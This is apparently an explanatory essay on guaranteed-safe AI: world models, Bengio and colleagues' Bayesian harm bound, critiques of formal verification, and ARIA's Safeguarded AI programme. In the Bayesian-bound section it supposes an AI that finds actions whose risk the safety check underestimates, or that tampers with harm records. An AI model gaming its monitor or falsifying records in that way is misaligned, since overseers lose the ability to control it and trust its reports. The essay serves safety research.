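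A second scale ranks world models. At level 1, the model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, experts have audited all of it, and at level 4 someone has formally verified that it is a sound simplification of physical law. One system can mix levels. For example, a self-driving car could have a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of other road users. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions hold and switch to a backup system with fewer requirements if they fail.

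Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for an imperfect world model. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1−ε)ⁿ

The formula doesn't specify the source of ε. It also suits occasional errors better than permanent ones. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being wrong from the start and is otherwise always right. The system is safe with probability at least 95% over any number of steps, but the formula with ε = 0.05 gives a probability of less than 5% over 60 steps.

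Estimating ε from past performance can cause the opposite mistake. A model may be accurate for a million ordinary steps and fail in the first unusual one, as with the drones whose battery defect matters only in frost. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI systems to create unprecedented situations themselves, so a developer cannot assume that future steps will resemble past ones.

### A bound on harm from many theories

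In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on the probability that an AI system's action causes harm. A safety check computes this bound before each action and blocks the action if the bound is above a threshold.

The system keeps a list of theories. A theory is a complete probabilistic model of the observations, and it also gives a probability of harm for each possible action. The system updates the probabilities of the theories by Bayes' rule. Suppose the list has three theories with equal priors, and the data so far have led to these invented numbers:

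| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

The posterior average is 2.3%, which is far too low if theory C is true. The highest value on the list, 90%, is a valid bound whenever the list contains the true theory, but using it would let any far-fetched theory block any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to ignore theories that the data have made very improbable, without dropping the true one.

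The guarantee relies on a known property of Bayesian updating. If the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior probability is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, which also gave the bound for certificate functions, then implies that with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of one third and δ = 4%, the posterior stays above 1.3% at all times with probability at least 96%.

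The method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory is kept at all times. As long as it is kept, the highest probability of harm among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

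With α = 1%, all three theories stay and the bound is 90%, with a confidence of 96%. With α = 5%, theory C drops out and the bound falls to 5%, but δ must then exceed 15%, so the confidence is below 85%. Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker bound that doesn't require selecting theories. It is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, here 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. With δ = 4%, this bound is 1.35, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

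In terms of the five forms, this guarantee is a worst case over a set determined by the data, with a confidence level over the data. The confidence level applies to all times jointly, so it does not fall with each update. If an engineer instead computed 100 separate 99% intervals, the confidence that all of them were correct would fall with each new interval. The harm bound, however, applies to each action separately, so the risk still accumulates. If 25 independent actions each have a 10% risk of harm, the probability of harm at least once is about 93%.

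A simpler rule applies if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. The system picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, here theory C, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds after enough observations, but they do not show how many are enough, so a developer cannot tell whether it already holds.

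They tested these checks on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and ten hidden yes-or-no weights determine which features raise the payout, so there are 1,024 possible sets of weights. A payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode, which means that the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The results from 10,000 episodes of up to 25 actions depended strongly on α:

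- With α close to 0, the check rejected almost every action. There were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.
- In between, it performed about as well as a check that uses the plain posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

With 1,024 equally probable theories, a guarantee at 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.005%. A high success rate can mislead. In the experiment, the check with a large α overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

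The slot machine was a favourable test because the true weights were always on the list and the program could update all 1,024 probabilities exactly. The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list. If it is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories that best match the observations. These may still be wrong about harm, just as the constant-offset model matches a drone's normal flights but fails near the edge of the band.

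A real system would also need a neural network to approximate the posterior, since nobody can list every theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting errors an open problem. In particular, the AI system that proposes actions might learn to find ones whose risk the network underestimates.

A system could also tamper with the records of harm. The theory that a variable shows whether harm occurred and the theory that it shows whether someone recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data cannot distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both on the list with high probability. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the check can block the first attempt to tamper.

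### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

The most common objection to these proposals is that the real world is too complex to model well enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to model the world and measure its starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares the required knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology and notes that the function of much human RNA is unknown.

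Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that are not in the physics model. A system has to infer these facts from data, so they remain uncertain. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable. They offer three replies to the objection as a whole.

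One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. In the drone example, the proof for gusts of up to 20 cm needs no theory of the weather, but a wider range of offsets quickly raises the worst-case risk. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can find a description of the world that is broad enough to be true without making the guarantee too weak to be useful.

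Critics doubt this most for human behaviour. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the position paper, describes the approach as suited to AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asks how anyone would construct a set certain to contain every way people might react. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set. That may work for pedestrians near a slow robot, whose speed has a physical limit. For an AI system that gives advice, a set containing everything a persuaded person might do would probably include serious harm, and the proof would fail. Seshia, another co-author of the proposal, had raised the same difficulty for cars in rush-hour traffic.

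Another reply is that many scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system assume it can reliably carry out complicated plans. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if AI systems can be that capable, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference has a gap, since a plan can succeed by one route but a guarantee has to cover every route to harm. For example, an AI system could shut down a power station without being able to predict all the consequences. Its knowledge might also be spread over learned weights that no person could audit.

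The last reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a critic can accept the reply and still conclude that no approach can currently guarantee the safety of an AI system that acts freely in the world.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "guarantee". A proof relative to a world model is conditional, and a monitor checks whether the proof's conditions still hold, as the drone's monitor does when it looks for a change in θ. Another commenter on the post dismisses the idea of useful and sound approximations as "risible", and adds that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless for someone who believed in the guarantee. The second remark would be right if the guarantee were unconditional.

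The objection is much weaker when the specification doesn't depend on unknown parts of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early projects. To refuse every sequence on a fixed list, a machine only needs to compare letters reliably. Proving that it never makes anything dangerous would require biological knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds considers out of reach. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

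### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the best-funded attempt described in these sources, has moved towards software. It is run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple led the programme at first. In its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the original plan from early 2024 aimed both to show that AI could deliver economic benefits in critical industries under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

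Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialised machine-learning research because AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the research was meant to develop would soon appear anyway. According to Ammann, ARIA moved the £18 million for that research into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists a total budget of £59 million and describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and physical systems.

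The first focus is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. So far, such proofs have required much more work as systems grow, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

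ARIA attributes the shift to urgency and faster feedback, not to the objection about world models. Still, a world model for software is much easier to get right, because people wrote the rules that a program follows. A proof can then cover every possible input, with a failure bound of zero relative to the model. The untested assumptions are then about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

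The programme still plans to extend its methods to energy, transport and medical devices, which again involve noise and uncertain parameters. Ammann wants its modelling language to handle both probabilities and sets of possibilities with no probabilities assigned, and to express an upper bound on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, for example, she suggests the goal may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

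As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs evidence that it applies to the system they are about to use.
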